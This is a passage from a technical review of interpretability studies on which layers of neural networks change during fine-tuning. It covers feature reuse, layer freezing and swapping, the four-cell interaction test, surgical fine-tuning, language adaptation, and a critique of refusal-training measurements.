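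Their approach describes computations that occur when the fine-tuned model runs, whereas the first approach gives a fine-tuned layer an input it might never receive in practice. Nuti and colleagues add up the components across layers to score individual prompts, but the same calculation could provide a depth profile. Reporting both versions would show how much the results depend on the choice of approach.

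### Why early features may need little change

The reuse explanation starts from the finding that early features are more general than late ones. A model that can already recognise words, grammar and common topics needs most of the same features to classify film reviews or follow instructions. But it has to turn those features into different outputs, so the later layers should change more.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, worked out when training changes a feature in a small mathematical model. Each feature $i$ has a strength $f_i$ on a given input and a direction $\phi_i$ in activation space. A reader $w$ combines the features into a prediction of the label $y$. With squared error and learning rate $\eta$, the average gradient step changes the feature's direction by

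$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j (w\cdot\phi_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j] - \mathbb{E}[y f_i]\Big)\,w.$$

The sum describes what the model currently predicts when feature $i$ is active, and $\mathbb{E}[y f_i]$ what it should predict. If the new task never activates the feature, both terms are zero and the feature does not change. If the task uses the feature the same way the reader already does, the terms cancel. If the feature should now count towards the opposite answer, it receives a large update.

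The equation has no term for depth because the model has only one layer of features. To explain delayed specialisation, one must also assume that the conflicts occur mainly in late layers. Masip and colleagues conjecture that changes may compound in deeper networks.

Reuse may also explain why updates are unequal. If early features already suit the task, the gradients for the weights that produce them should be small or inconsistent, so those weights should move less under ordinary training. The equal-step control forces them to move anyway, so the larger early changes it produced are not evidence against reuse.

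### New output heads can distort good features

Features can change even when they already suit the task. People who fine-tune a model for classification often replace its output head with a new one that has random weights. The new head makes poor predictions at first, and training reduces the error by adjusting both the head and the features below it.

Suppose the prediction is $w\phi$, the correct answer is 1, and pretraining has produced a suitable feature, $\phi = 1$. The correct head would be $w = 1$, but the new head starts at 0.2. If training takes very small gradient steps on both numbers, it ends with $w$ at about 0.79 and $\phi$ at about 1.26. The prediction is now correct, but the feature has moved by 26% although it was already suitable. If the head had started at 1, neither number would have changed.

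*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this effect in a two-layer linear network. Training changes features only along the directions that appear in its examples. The head then adapts to the changed features, so it can make errors on unfamiliar inputs, whose features have changed less.

One remedy tested on image-processing networks is to train only the head first, then fine-tune the whole network. This reduced the change in features by a factor of 10 to 100 and improved accuracy, especially on images unlike the training data.

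| Training method | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Whole network, new head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extended the analysis to RoBERTa and found that feature change depends on the size of the head's weights as well as the head's accuracy. In their approximation, doubling the head's weights also doubles the movement of the features but quadruples the effect of that movement on the output, so correcting an error takes less movement. On RTE, a small inference dataset, training the head alone made its weights about 40 times as large. Fine-tuning the whole model from that point changed the features by 4.7 on their measure, compared with 21.6 from a random head. Artificially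 enlarging the head also reduced feature change. However, researchers typically use lower learning rates after training the head, which may account for some of the difference between the two methods.

These studies measured the features just below the head, so they do not show how the distortion varies with depth. The distortion may have added to the late change in some of the BERT classification results. It cannot explain the slopes in Billa's experiments, which either kept the pretrained head or used no head. Instruction tuning also usually keeps the language model's original output head.

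### Testing reuse with different objectives

If the reuse explanation is right, an objective that requires very different outputs should change late layers more while leaving early layers much the same. Billa found that objectives further from pretraining tend to produce steeper profiles, which fits this prediction.

Billa based that distance on how each objective would push the pretrained model's last-layer activations. For each objective, these pushes form a matrix with one row for each of 64,000 text samples. The main distance is the Procrustes distance between two such matrices. The second measure, 1 minus the cosine between their average rows, compares only the overall direction of the push.

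The pretraining objective has a distance of zero by definition and usually produces one of the gentler slopes, so it could create a correlation on its own. When it was removed, the pooled correlation across models rose slightly for the main distance, from 0.68 to 0.71, and fell from 0.56 to 0.47 for the cosine measure.

The two measures differ most on filling in missing stretches of text. In BERT-base, the distance between this objective and predicting single missing words was 1.32 out of about 1.41 by the main measure, but only 0.03 by the cosine measure. The slope for filling in stretches was also close to that of the pretraining objective, probably because both tasks use the same output head. A distant objective can also fail to produce a steep profile if the model cannot learn it. Mamba made almost no progress on the same kind of task, and its slope was about the same as for ordinary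 next-word prediction.

However, both measures use only the last layer. They show how different the demands on the output are, but not whether early features can serve the new objective. The slope is also an indirect test, because it can become steeper even when early layers change. The full profiles are more informative, and the table shows them as Procrustes distances for two of the models when every layer had the same learning rate.

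| Model | Objective | Cosine-based distance from pretraining | Change at depth 0.10 | Change at depth 0.40 | Change at last depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Missing words | 0 | 0.099 | 0.145 | 0.270 |
| RoBERTa-base | Missing stretches | 0.008 | 0.099 | 0.152 | 0.295 |
| RoBERTa-base | Barlow Twins | 1.000 | 0.134 | 0.249 | 0.668 |
| RoBERTa-base | SimCSE | 1.045 | 0.105 | 0.254 | 0.676 |
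| Pythia-160m | Next word | 0 | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.285 |
| Pythia-160m | Missing stretches | 0.893 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.332 |
| Pythia-160m | SimCSE | 0.903 | 0.245 | 1.19 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-160m | Barlow Twins | 1.041 | 0.310 | 0.915 | 0.539 |

RoBERTa fits the prediction fairly well. SimCSE changed its shallowest depth only 6% more than training to predict missing words did, but changed its last depth two and a half times as much. In Pythia, SimCSE doubled the change at the shallowest depth and increased it elevenfold at a depth of 0.40. Either Pythia's early and middle features were less suitable for SimCSE, or training changed them even though it did not need to. The distance from pretraining does not show which explanation is correct.

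### Reuse in newer models

More recent studies have looked for reuse in individual features and components. *DLM-Scope* (2026) took dictionaries of features from the base version of Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked text over several rounds, and tested them on the instruction-tuned version. The dictionaries transferred well at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but less well at layer 27, the deepest one tested. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of training. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Each layer had its own dictionary, so the exact ratios may not be meaningful, but both results suggest that early features change little during post-training.

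Fine-tuning can change how a model processes text before the last layers, even when it reuses early representations. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined an OLMo 2 model before and after SFT by copying activations from one version into the other. Copying the activations for a passage of text did not transfer the difference in behaviour at any of the 12 layers tested, so the two versions seem to have represented the passage interchangeably but used it differently. However, copying the activations for the instruction that preceded the passage moved the base model 34% to 48% of the way towards the fine-tuned one at layers 6 to 10, so some of the relevant change had already appeared in the early and middle layers.

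*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a case where the effect of late components barely changed. It compared attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part, in a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The ten strongest late heads had almost the same average effect on the answers in both models, at 0.117 and 0.118, while the average effect of the ten strongest early heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Fine-tuning had apparently kept an existing route to the output and strengthened what fed into it. The early heads themselves may not have changed much, since a head's effect also depends on its input and on how later layers use its output. Late changes can similarly depend on the state that earlier layers supply, and *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) found that this dependence varies between fine-tuned models.

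## Whether the most changed layers produce the new behaviour

A large change in a layer's activations may have little effect on what the model does. The change may lie along directions that later layers don't use, or it may raise the scores of all possible answers equally. To find out which layers produce a new behaviour, researchers have to intervene on them. They can freeze layers, train them alone or swap them between the base and fine-tuned models, then measure the behaviour again.

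*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 fine-tuned models, reports that weight change grew towards the output, but that improved performance correlated best with weight change at a relative depth of about 0.6. Without an intervention, this correlation doesn't establish that changes in the middle layers improved performance, since better training data might have caused both.

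Repeating a measurement doesn't show that the most changed layer produces the new behaviour. In the example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, CKA differed most at the third-to-last layer. The CKA profile across layers was nearly identical for paraphrased prompts and for three separate fine-tuning runs, with correlations of 0.99. The paper still classes the result as correlational and says it does not establish that the layer is sufficient for the new behaviour.

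A behaviour can also become visible in late layers without originating in them. Zhao and colleagues used the output of each layer of OLMo2-32B to predict the next token directly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 of 64 layers. It then rose above 0.60 before falling to 0.52 at the last layer. As with the logit lens, earlier layers may already hold the answer in a form this method cannot decode.

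### Freezing layers during training

Merchant and colleagues froze BERT's embeddings and lowest layers, trained the rest, and repeated this with more and more layers frozen. On natural language inference, accuracy did not fall significantly until the freeze reached the last two of the 12 layers. On question answering, the score fell significantly once three or fewer layers could change. Parsing performance fell with even fewer layers frozen. This order matches the similarity profiles, where parsing changed the most layers and inference the fewest.

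Changing the weights in a few late layers can therefore be enough to learn inference, as long as the earlier layers keep their pretrained features. But this does not show that the late layers have to change, because Merchant and colleagues never froze the late layers while training the earlier ones.

Another experiment suggests that these tasks do not need the late layers. Researchers removed BERT's upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. With only three layers, the model did about as well on natural language inference as the full network, and five layers were enough for question answering. However, layer 3 sat directly below the output head in the three-layer model, and it might not have learned the task as well with nine pretrained layers above it.

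Freezing the late layers tests more directly whether they are necessary. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports such a test on models that process both images and text. Reinforcement learning changed these models mainly in their middle and late layers. When the researchers froze the late layers during training, the improvements disappeared, so the other layers could not compensate, at least with that training method.

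*Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) reports a different result for robot-control models. These models include an "action expert", a group of layers that produces the robot's movements. The researchers trained one layer at a time and froze the others. Training any one of several deeper layers in the action expert matched full fine-tuning, so no single one of them is necessary. The training also altered attention in the frozen layers, so the new behaviour involved more than the trained layer.

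### Training one segment at a time

To compare different depths of the same language models, Zhao and colleagues divided the layers into five equal segments and applied LoRA only to chosen segments, keeping the total number of trainable parameters roughly constant. A five-digit code marks each trained segment with a 1.

The paper labels these codes inconsistently. The main text calls 10000 the bottom segment and 00001 the top one, and it links 00001 to the output mapping. The digits must therefore run from input to output, but an appendix calls 10000 "top-layer". The main text also describes 01000, the best code for OLMo2-7B, as "upper-middle", although it covers relative depths of 0.2 to 0.4.

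Training only that segment gave an accuracy of 0.375 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 0.28 for LoRA on all layers. The best layers to train in the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models also excluded both ends of the network, but training them beat LoRA on all layers by only 0.03. Training only the last fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 for all layers. Training only the first fifth also gave poor results, with 0.22 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.25 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

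Zhao and colleagues also divided the 13-billion-parameter model into ten segments and trained each one separately. The table gives the accuracy on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language.

| Relative depth of trained segment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.450 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 0.459 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 0.469 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.476 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.477 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.475 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.450 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.422 |
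| 0.8–0.9 | 0.397 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.382 |

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the whole of this model, attention weights near the output changed most. However, training only the last tenth of the network gave the worst results. They recommend training layers between 0.2 and 0.8 of the way through the network, but their results support a narrower range. Training the layers from 0.6 to 0.7 worked no better than training those next to the input, and training the layers from 0.7 to 0.8 worked worse.

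Comparing a single segment with LoRA on all layers isolates the effect of depth less well than comparing segments with each other. If the total number of trainable parameters stays the same, a single segment gets about five times as many per layer. The GSM8K scores are also puzzling, because the 7-billion-parameter model's best score was higher than the 32-billion-parameter model's. Something other than mathematical ability, such as the format of the answers, may have affected the scores.

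These experiments show where new weights help most when all the other weights stay fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so it might produce the same skill in a different way.

*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) better supports a role for the layers that change most. After a trial fine-tuning run, the researchers ranked the layers by weight change and added new trainable parameters only to the top 9 or 10. This performed as well as adding parameters to every layer, and it cut the trainable parameters from about 60% of the full model to about 30%. Weight change was therefore a usable guide to where to add parameters in this case. To show that it was a good guide, the chosen layers would also have to outperform 9 or 10 layers picked at random.

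### Exchanging layers between the two models

Freezing and selective training show what layers can learn. To find out what they do in a fine-tuned model, researchers can swap parts of it with the corresponding parts of the base model.

Zhao and colleagues replaced blocks of layers in the base model with their fine-tuned counterparts, and vice versa. In one of these tests on OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They found a similar pattern on other datasets and concluded that new knowledge is probably mainly in the middle layers.

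Such small effects are weak evidence for that conclusion. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so a difference of 0.003 is about 42 questions. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, which instruction tuning may barely affect. If the base and fine-tuned models score about the same, swapping their layers cannot reveal much about where a new behaviour comes from.

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock swapped layers between model versions to study a behaviour that did change. He asked models whether a human or an AI had written a German textbook summary, and measured their sensitivity with $d'$, which is zero at chance and negative when a model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. SFT made Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, worse at this task. He then joined the first eight layers of one version to the remaining layers of the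 other.

| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The model with base early layers and fine-tuned late layers did at least as well as the base model, which suggests that the late layers did not produce the decline. Placing eight fine-tuned early layers below 24 base layers was enough to ruin performance. In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers similarly produced the full decline, although undoing it took 16 base layers.

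A similarity profile might not have drawn attention to these early layers. On the tokens of the summaries, CKA between the base and fine-tuned versions was at least 0.97 at every layer in both models. (With only 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, the chance level may be high.)

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The combination with fine-tuned early layers scored −0.50, far below the fine-tuned model's −0.04, so joining mismatched layers can have effects of its own. The result also held in only one direction when Laubrock used short chat messages instead of summaries. Eight base layers still removed the effect of SFT in Apertus, but producing it took 16 fine-tuned layers instead of eight.

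Removing a behaviour and producing it are different tests. Suppose inserting base activations at layer 10 makes a fine-tuned model behave like the base model again. The new behaviour may come from changes in layers 1 to 10, or from changes in later layers that work only with fine-tuned input. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) draw the same distinction in *Representational Inertia*. They found that the amount of weight change at each depth did not predict the depth at which behaviour reverted across 29 combinations of models and behaviours.

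Researchers can also copy attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every other token, instead of whole layers. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) did this between checkpoints of Tulu and OLMo models to study how cues in a prompt affect the answer. Copying the patterns in a band of middle layers transferred 61% to 73% of the difference in behaviour. Each of 20 random sets of six layers from outside those identified as important transferred less than 30%.

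### New behaviour from unchanged answering layers

A new behaviour can sometimes appear even when every layer uses its base weights to write the answer. As a transformer processes a prompt, each layer stores vectors called keys and values for every token, and attention uses them to process later tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had a fine-tuned model process the prompt and then had the base model write the answer using the stored vectors. They tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with LoRA on 12 tasks.

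Response habits, such as always answering in German, generally transferred to the base model. Broader tendencies, such as giving bad advice, also transferred to a substantial degree, although some transferred fully only if the fine-tuned model also supplied the stored vectors for the answer as it was generated. Skills such as extracting records in a structured format mostly did not transfer.

The reverse exchange had a similar result. When a fine-tuned model used the base model's stored vectors, it usually lost its new habits but kept most of its skills. The habits therefore depended on how the fine-tuned model processed the prompt, while the skills depended on its weights as it answered.

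For a habit like answering in German, the late layers do not need their fine-tuned weights while the model writes the answer. But the stored vectors come from every layer, so the experiment does not show at what depth the important change occurred. The division between habits and skills may also depend on the training method, since models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning relied less on their own stored vectors.

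### How target tokens can imitate depth specialisation

Another common method is to disturb some of the layers in a single model and measure how much worse its predictions become. Disturbing early layers may do more damage on mathematics than on encyclopaedia articles, while disturbing late layers does not. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* that this pattern does not necessarily mean the early layers specialise in mathematics, because the model has to predict different kinds of token in the two kinds of text.

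Let $D_E$ and $D_L$ be the loss of accuracy from disturbing the early and late layers. For text of interest $R$ and reference text $N$, the comparison is

$$I = \big[D_E(R) - D_E(N)\big] - \big[D_L(R) - D_L(N)\big].$$

A positive value appears to show that early layers matter more for $R$.

Suppose that spaces make up 10% of the tokens to predict in the mathematics text and 2% in the encyclopaedia text. Disturbing the early layers has no effect at all. Disturbing the late layers makes the model guess "space" more often, which raises accuracy on spaces by 0.5 in both texts and changes nothing else. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.05 on the mathematics and 0.01 on the encyclopaedia. A rise in accuracy counts as negative damage, so

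$$I = [0 - 0] - [-0.05 - (-0.01)] = 0.04.$$

The early layers appear to specialise in mathematics, although disturbing them did nothing.

Something similar happened in real models. Li, Li and colleagues compared GSM8K solutions with Wikipedia text. They disturbed the first or last third of the layers by moving each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average, and scored the model on the token three positions ahead. The table gives $I$ for all tokens, whitespace tokens and non-whitespace tokens.

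| Model | All tokens | Whitespace only | Whitespace excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.025 | 0.52 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.043 | 0.82 | −0.033 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.042 | 0.72 | −0.013 |

Whitespace made up 8% to 10% of the tokens in the GSM8K solutions, but it reversed the overall result in all three models. Disturbing the late layers made a single space the most likely prediction at 70% to 91% of positions in those solutions, so accuracy on whitespace rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. On Wikipedia text, the most common prediction became a comma or "and", so accuracy on whitespace changed much less.

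The reversal also occurred in other pairs of texts. Across five pairs that differed in how much whitespace they contained, all 14 positive results became negative without whitespace. Li, Li and colleagues recommend reporting which kinds of token each text contains, calculating the effect separately for each kind, and checking whether the overall result keeps its sign when both texts have the same mixture of token kinds.

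They studied individual models, not pairs of base and fine-tuned models. But the same error could occur if someone disturbed a fine-tuned model's layers and compared the damage on its training task with the damage on ordinary text.

### The four-cell test

One way to avoid this error is to score the same tokens in every condition. Yifan Zhou does this in *Same Targets, Different Computation* to test whether a change in the late layers works without the changes in earlier ones.

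The test divides both models at the same layer. Let $U_B$ and $U_D$ be the residual streams that reach this boundary in the base and fine-tuned models, and let $L_B$ and $L_D$ be their late stacks, meaning all the layers from the boundary to the output. (The $D$ stands for "descendant", Zhou's term for the fine-tuned model.) For released models, Zhou runs both on the same prompt until they first prefer different next tokens. If $t^+$ is the fine-tuned model's choice and $t^-$ is the base model's, the score is

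$$Y(U,L) = \text{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \text{logit}_{U,L}(t^-),$$

where a logit is a token's score before the model converts the scores to probabilities. There are four combinations of early state and late stack. Replacing the base late stack with the fine-tuned one has an effect of

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B,L_D) - Y(U_B,L_B)$$

on the base model's early state, and

$$\Delta_D = Y(U_D,L_D) - Y(U_D,L_B)$$

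on the fine-tuned model's early state. The difference between these effects,

$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B,$$

measures how much the late change depends on the earlier ones.

For example, suppose the score is −2 when both parts come from the base model, −1 with only a fine-tuned late stack, 0 with only a fine-tuned early state, and 3 with both. Then $\Delta_B$ is 1, $\Delta_D$ is 3 and $C$ is 2. The fine-tuned late stack has some effect by itself, but a much larger one with the input it had during training. The early change depends on the late one to the same extent, because it adds 2 with the base late stack and 4 with the fine-tuned one. A positive $C$ therefore shows that the two parts work together, but not which matters more.

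OpenMath2 is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the score by 3.43 logits when applied to the base model's early state and by 3.28 when applied to OpenMath2's own early state, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The late layers therefore produced this effect without the fine-tuned early layers.

Instruction tuning gave a different result. Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and placed the boundary between early and late layers at a relative depth of about 0.6. On average, the instruction-tuned model's late layers added 0.76 logits when they received the base model's early state and 2.44 when they received the early state of their own model. They made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases with the base state and 51% with their own. Someone who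 tested the late layers only inside the fine-tuned model could easily credit them with the full 2.44 logits, although less than a third of that effect remains with the base state.

The interaction was positive in all five pairs at every boundary Zhou tried, so the choice of boundary does not explain it. Its average did fall, from 1.67 with the boundary at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.34 when the late stack was only the last layer. Aligning the two models' activations first barely changed the result, so a simple rotation of the activations does not explain it either.

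The interaction can differ greatly even between models with the same base. Zhou compared seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a common set of prompts, and the interaction ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final version of Tulu. In Tulu's earlier training stages, it was 0.46 after SFT and 1.73 after preference tuning, so the late changes worked fairly independently after SFT but much less so after preference tuning. These stages differ in both data and method, so the comparison does not show what caused the increase.

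### Familiar instructions and invented codes

Zhou ran a controlled experiment to find one possible cause. Zhou used LoRA to train two copies of the same base model on the same problems and answers, with each answer in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. One copy received ordinary instructions for the format, while the other received invented codes, such as "DAX", and had to learn which format each code meant. The prompts were otherwise the same. Zhou repeated this three times with each of two base models.

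| Base model | Run | $C$, familiar instructions | $C$, invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The invented codes made the late stack more dependent on its own early layers in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. This difference would not have been detectable from the models' behaviour or the overall amount of weight change, since all the fine-tuned models used the right format at least 99.8% of the time and the LoRA updates were of similar size with both kinds of cue.

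Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already puts the base model into a state that the new late layers can use. An invented code means nothing to the base model, so earlier layers have to learn to interpret it first. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not trace the computation inside those layers.

The size of the effect also varied about threefold between runs of the same model. Five of the six Llama values for $C$ were negative, which means that the late stack had a larger effect on the base state than on its own fine-tuned state. The fine-tuned early layers may have already made the right token likely, leaving the late layers less to add. The experiment is evidence of a difference between the two kinds of cue, but not that new behaviours generally depend on early layers.

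The four-cell test also covers only one token at a time. For the released models, that token is the first one where the two versions disagree, and the interaction was only 56% as large at later disagreements. A combined model that ranks the right token higher at that point might still fail to write a good answer. Testing that would require generating whole answers with the combined model, which Laubrock's and Zhou's experiments did not do.

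Testing whether late layers are sufficient for a behaviour requires combining the fine-tuned late layers with the base model's early layers. If the behaviour disappears, it may still become visible in the late layers, but they depend on changes in the early layers that a search limited to the late layers would miss.

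## Fine-tuning that changes early or middle layers

Several studies seem to show that some kinds of fine-tuning act mainly on early or middle layers. Most of them measured how well a model learns when only certain layers can change, and few measured how far the weights or activations moved. Since the most useful layers to train are not always the ones that change most, many of these results are compatible with delayed specialisation. The depth profile does differ in some cases, such as parsing in BERT, where change began less than halfway up the network.

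### Corrupted images and changed labels

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on one set of images and adapted them to a smaller set that differed in a particular way. Their method, surgical fine-tuning, updates only one block of neighbouring layers. Most of their networks were ResNets, which scan images with small filters and are not transformers.

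They compared three kinds of difference between the two sets:

- damaged inputs, such as photographs with added noise;
- new members of familiar categories, such as different kinds of vegetable;
- a new relationship between images and labels, as when label 0 becomes 9 and label 1 becomes 8.

Training only the first block worked best for damaged inputs, a middle block for new members of existing categories, and the last layer for changed labels. In each case, training the best block gave higher accuracy than training the whole network. On small photographs damaged in various ways, training only the first block beat training the whole network by almost 3% on average.

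The best layer to fine-tune can depend on what has changed. Take a two-layer network that computes $v \cdot \max(0, wx)$, with $v = w = 1$. If every input changes sign, changing $w$ to −1 restores the correct outputs. Changing $v$ cannot, because the first layer now outputs 0 whenever the answer should be positive. If the labels change sign instead, changing $v$ to −1 works, but with $v$ fixed at 1, no value of $w$ can make the output negative. Lee and colleagues proved similar results for two-layer networks.

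They also tested a vision transformer. The table gives its accuracy after they trained different parts of it on medical images from other hospitals, with different lighting, and on satellite images of other regions, with different buildings.

| Part trained | Medical images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Whole network | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Input embedding | 95.6% | 36.0% |
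| First three layers | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three layers | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Output layer only | 90.1% | 36.9% |

These results measure how useful it is to train particular layers, and some of the benefit came from leaving already suitable layers unchanged. On damaged photographs, the advantage of training only the first block shrank as training data increased. In another experiment, the network adapted continuously to unlabelled damaged images. Updating every layer reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

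### Unfamiliar text

Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023), in *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, applied surgical fine-tuning to BERT. They used about 100 examples to estimate how strongly small changes to each layer's weights would affect the model's predictions, ranked the layers by this estimate, and trained only the top one to five. The score was within about 5 percentage points of full fine-tuning on almost every task. The highest-ranked layers varied between tasks.

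This supports training a few layers, but it only weakly tests whether the kind of shift determines which layers to train, because Lodha and colleagues sorted existing tasks into categories by judgement. For example, they treated one inference dataset as a case of language changing over time. A stricter test would alter one property of the input and keep the task the same. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes such a design for robot-control models that separately changes the scene's appearance, its layout, the objects and the wording of the instruction.

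Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) provide stronger evidence that early layers can matter for text. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, they continued training ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on biomedical text. They trained some models to predict masked words throughout, and others to predict the next word for most of the training before returning to masked words for a short final phase. In French, this detour raised the average score on eight biomedical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6.

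The final models were compared using CKA, and two masked-word runs with different random seeds were used to measure how much models differ by chance. In layers 0 to 7 of 22, the detour made 5 to 44 times as much difference as a change of seed. In the middle and late layers, it made about as much difference as a change of seed.

Both kinds of training changed the middle and late layers heavily, and even the two masked-word runs differed by about 0.50 overall, measured as 1 − CKA. The early layers stand out because they normally vary so little between runs, not because they changed most.

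Those early changes were still necessary for the improvement. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 0 to 7 during the next-word phase, the average score fell to 59.3, statistically indistinguishable from the score after masked-word training alone. Freezing layers 8 to 14 gave 61.2, so most of the benefit remained. They did not try freezing the last seven layers.

The early layers did not produce the improvement on their own, though. Copying them from the detour model into the masked-word model lowered the score on one task by 0.9 points, while copying the middle layers recovered 35% of the gap. The benefit probably depended on later layers that had trained alongside the new early ones.

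The gain was only 0.3 to 0.8 points in English. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that the English model had probably already seen biomedical text, so its early layers needed less adjustment. This resembles the result for damaged images, but the French and English experiments also differed in their models, data and tasks.

### New languages

Fine-tuning a model on a language can change the weights in both its earliest and latest layers. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. The attention weights changed most in the first couple and last couple of the 32 layers. Copies fine-tuned on mathematics problems in English changed mainly in the second half of the network.

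The maps show how many rows of each weight matrix had an average change above a threshold. This threshold was almost twice as high for the language example as for the mathematics one, so the maps show where each model changed but can't be used to compare how much the two models changed.

Resetting the first five and last two layers of the mathematics models to their original weights did not remove the improvement in mathematics. Replacing those layers with layers from a language-trained model improved results on mathematics problems in the four languages by 10% on average, compared with the separate models and other ways of merging them. The method still worked when only three early layers, and no late ones, were taken directly from the language-trained model. This suggests the early layers contributed much of the benefit.

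*ELO* (2026) reports a similar result for continued pretraining of Llama 3.1 in Korean. Training the first and last layers gave some of the best results, while training layers 8 and 24 worked poorly. Training layers 1 and 16 brought little improvement, so training the first layer without the last was not enough. *Enemray* (2026) applies the same principle to Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic, by training only the first ten and last two of 42 layers during continued pretraining.

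Weight changes do not always follow this two-ended pattern. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) found the largest changes in the input embeddings and the output head, followed by feed-forward matrices in the middle-to-late layers. However, it measured absolute rather than relative change, which makes changes in large matrices look bigger, and the embeddings and output head are often among a model's largest matrices.

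### Refusal training

Chopra suggests that safety training is an exception to the pattern of late layers changing more than early ones. Refusal training altered 30 SAE features at layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B and only 10 at layer 22, while the other three tasks altered at least as many features at layer 22 as at layer 7. These figures are not counts of all the features that changed.

To select features, Chopra took the main directions in which the old and new activations differed, keeping enough to explain 90% of the variation, up to 50 directions. Chopra then moved the original activations along each direction and counted how many features switched on or off. For each direction that switched unusually many features, the analysis kept the ten that switched most often. The reported total of features is therefore always ten times the number of these directions.

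| Task | Flagged directions, layer 7 | Reported features, layer 7 | Flagged directions, layer 22 | Reported features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Refusal | 3 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| Tool calling | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The comparison of 30 with 10 is a comparison of three directions with one. Even those three may not have been unusual. A direction was flagged if it switched at least 1.5 standard deviations more features than average, but if none did, the analysis took the top five, or all of them if there were fewer than five.

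For refusal training, one direction explained 89.29% of the variation at layer 7, just short of the 90% threshold, so the analysis probably kept only three directions. Among three numbers, none can be more than 1.41 standard deviations above the average, so the fallback would have selected all three. The count at layer 7 may therefore be larger because the change there was so simple.

Chopra found the same totals, 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, when using SAEs with smaller dictionaries. This adds little support, because the directions came from the activations and were the same each time. The selected features also had little to do with refusal. An AI model that labelled them put only 2 of the 30 at layer 7 in the safety category.

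Overall, the activations and SAE features still changed most at layer 22, as in the other tasks. A fairer comparison would count every feature that switched between the original and fine-tuned models at each layer. It would also test models besides this 1-billion-parameter one, preferably including one without earlier instruction tuning, since that tuning may already have taught this model to refuse.

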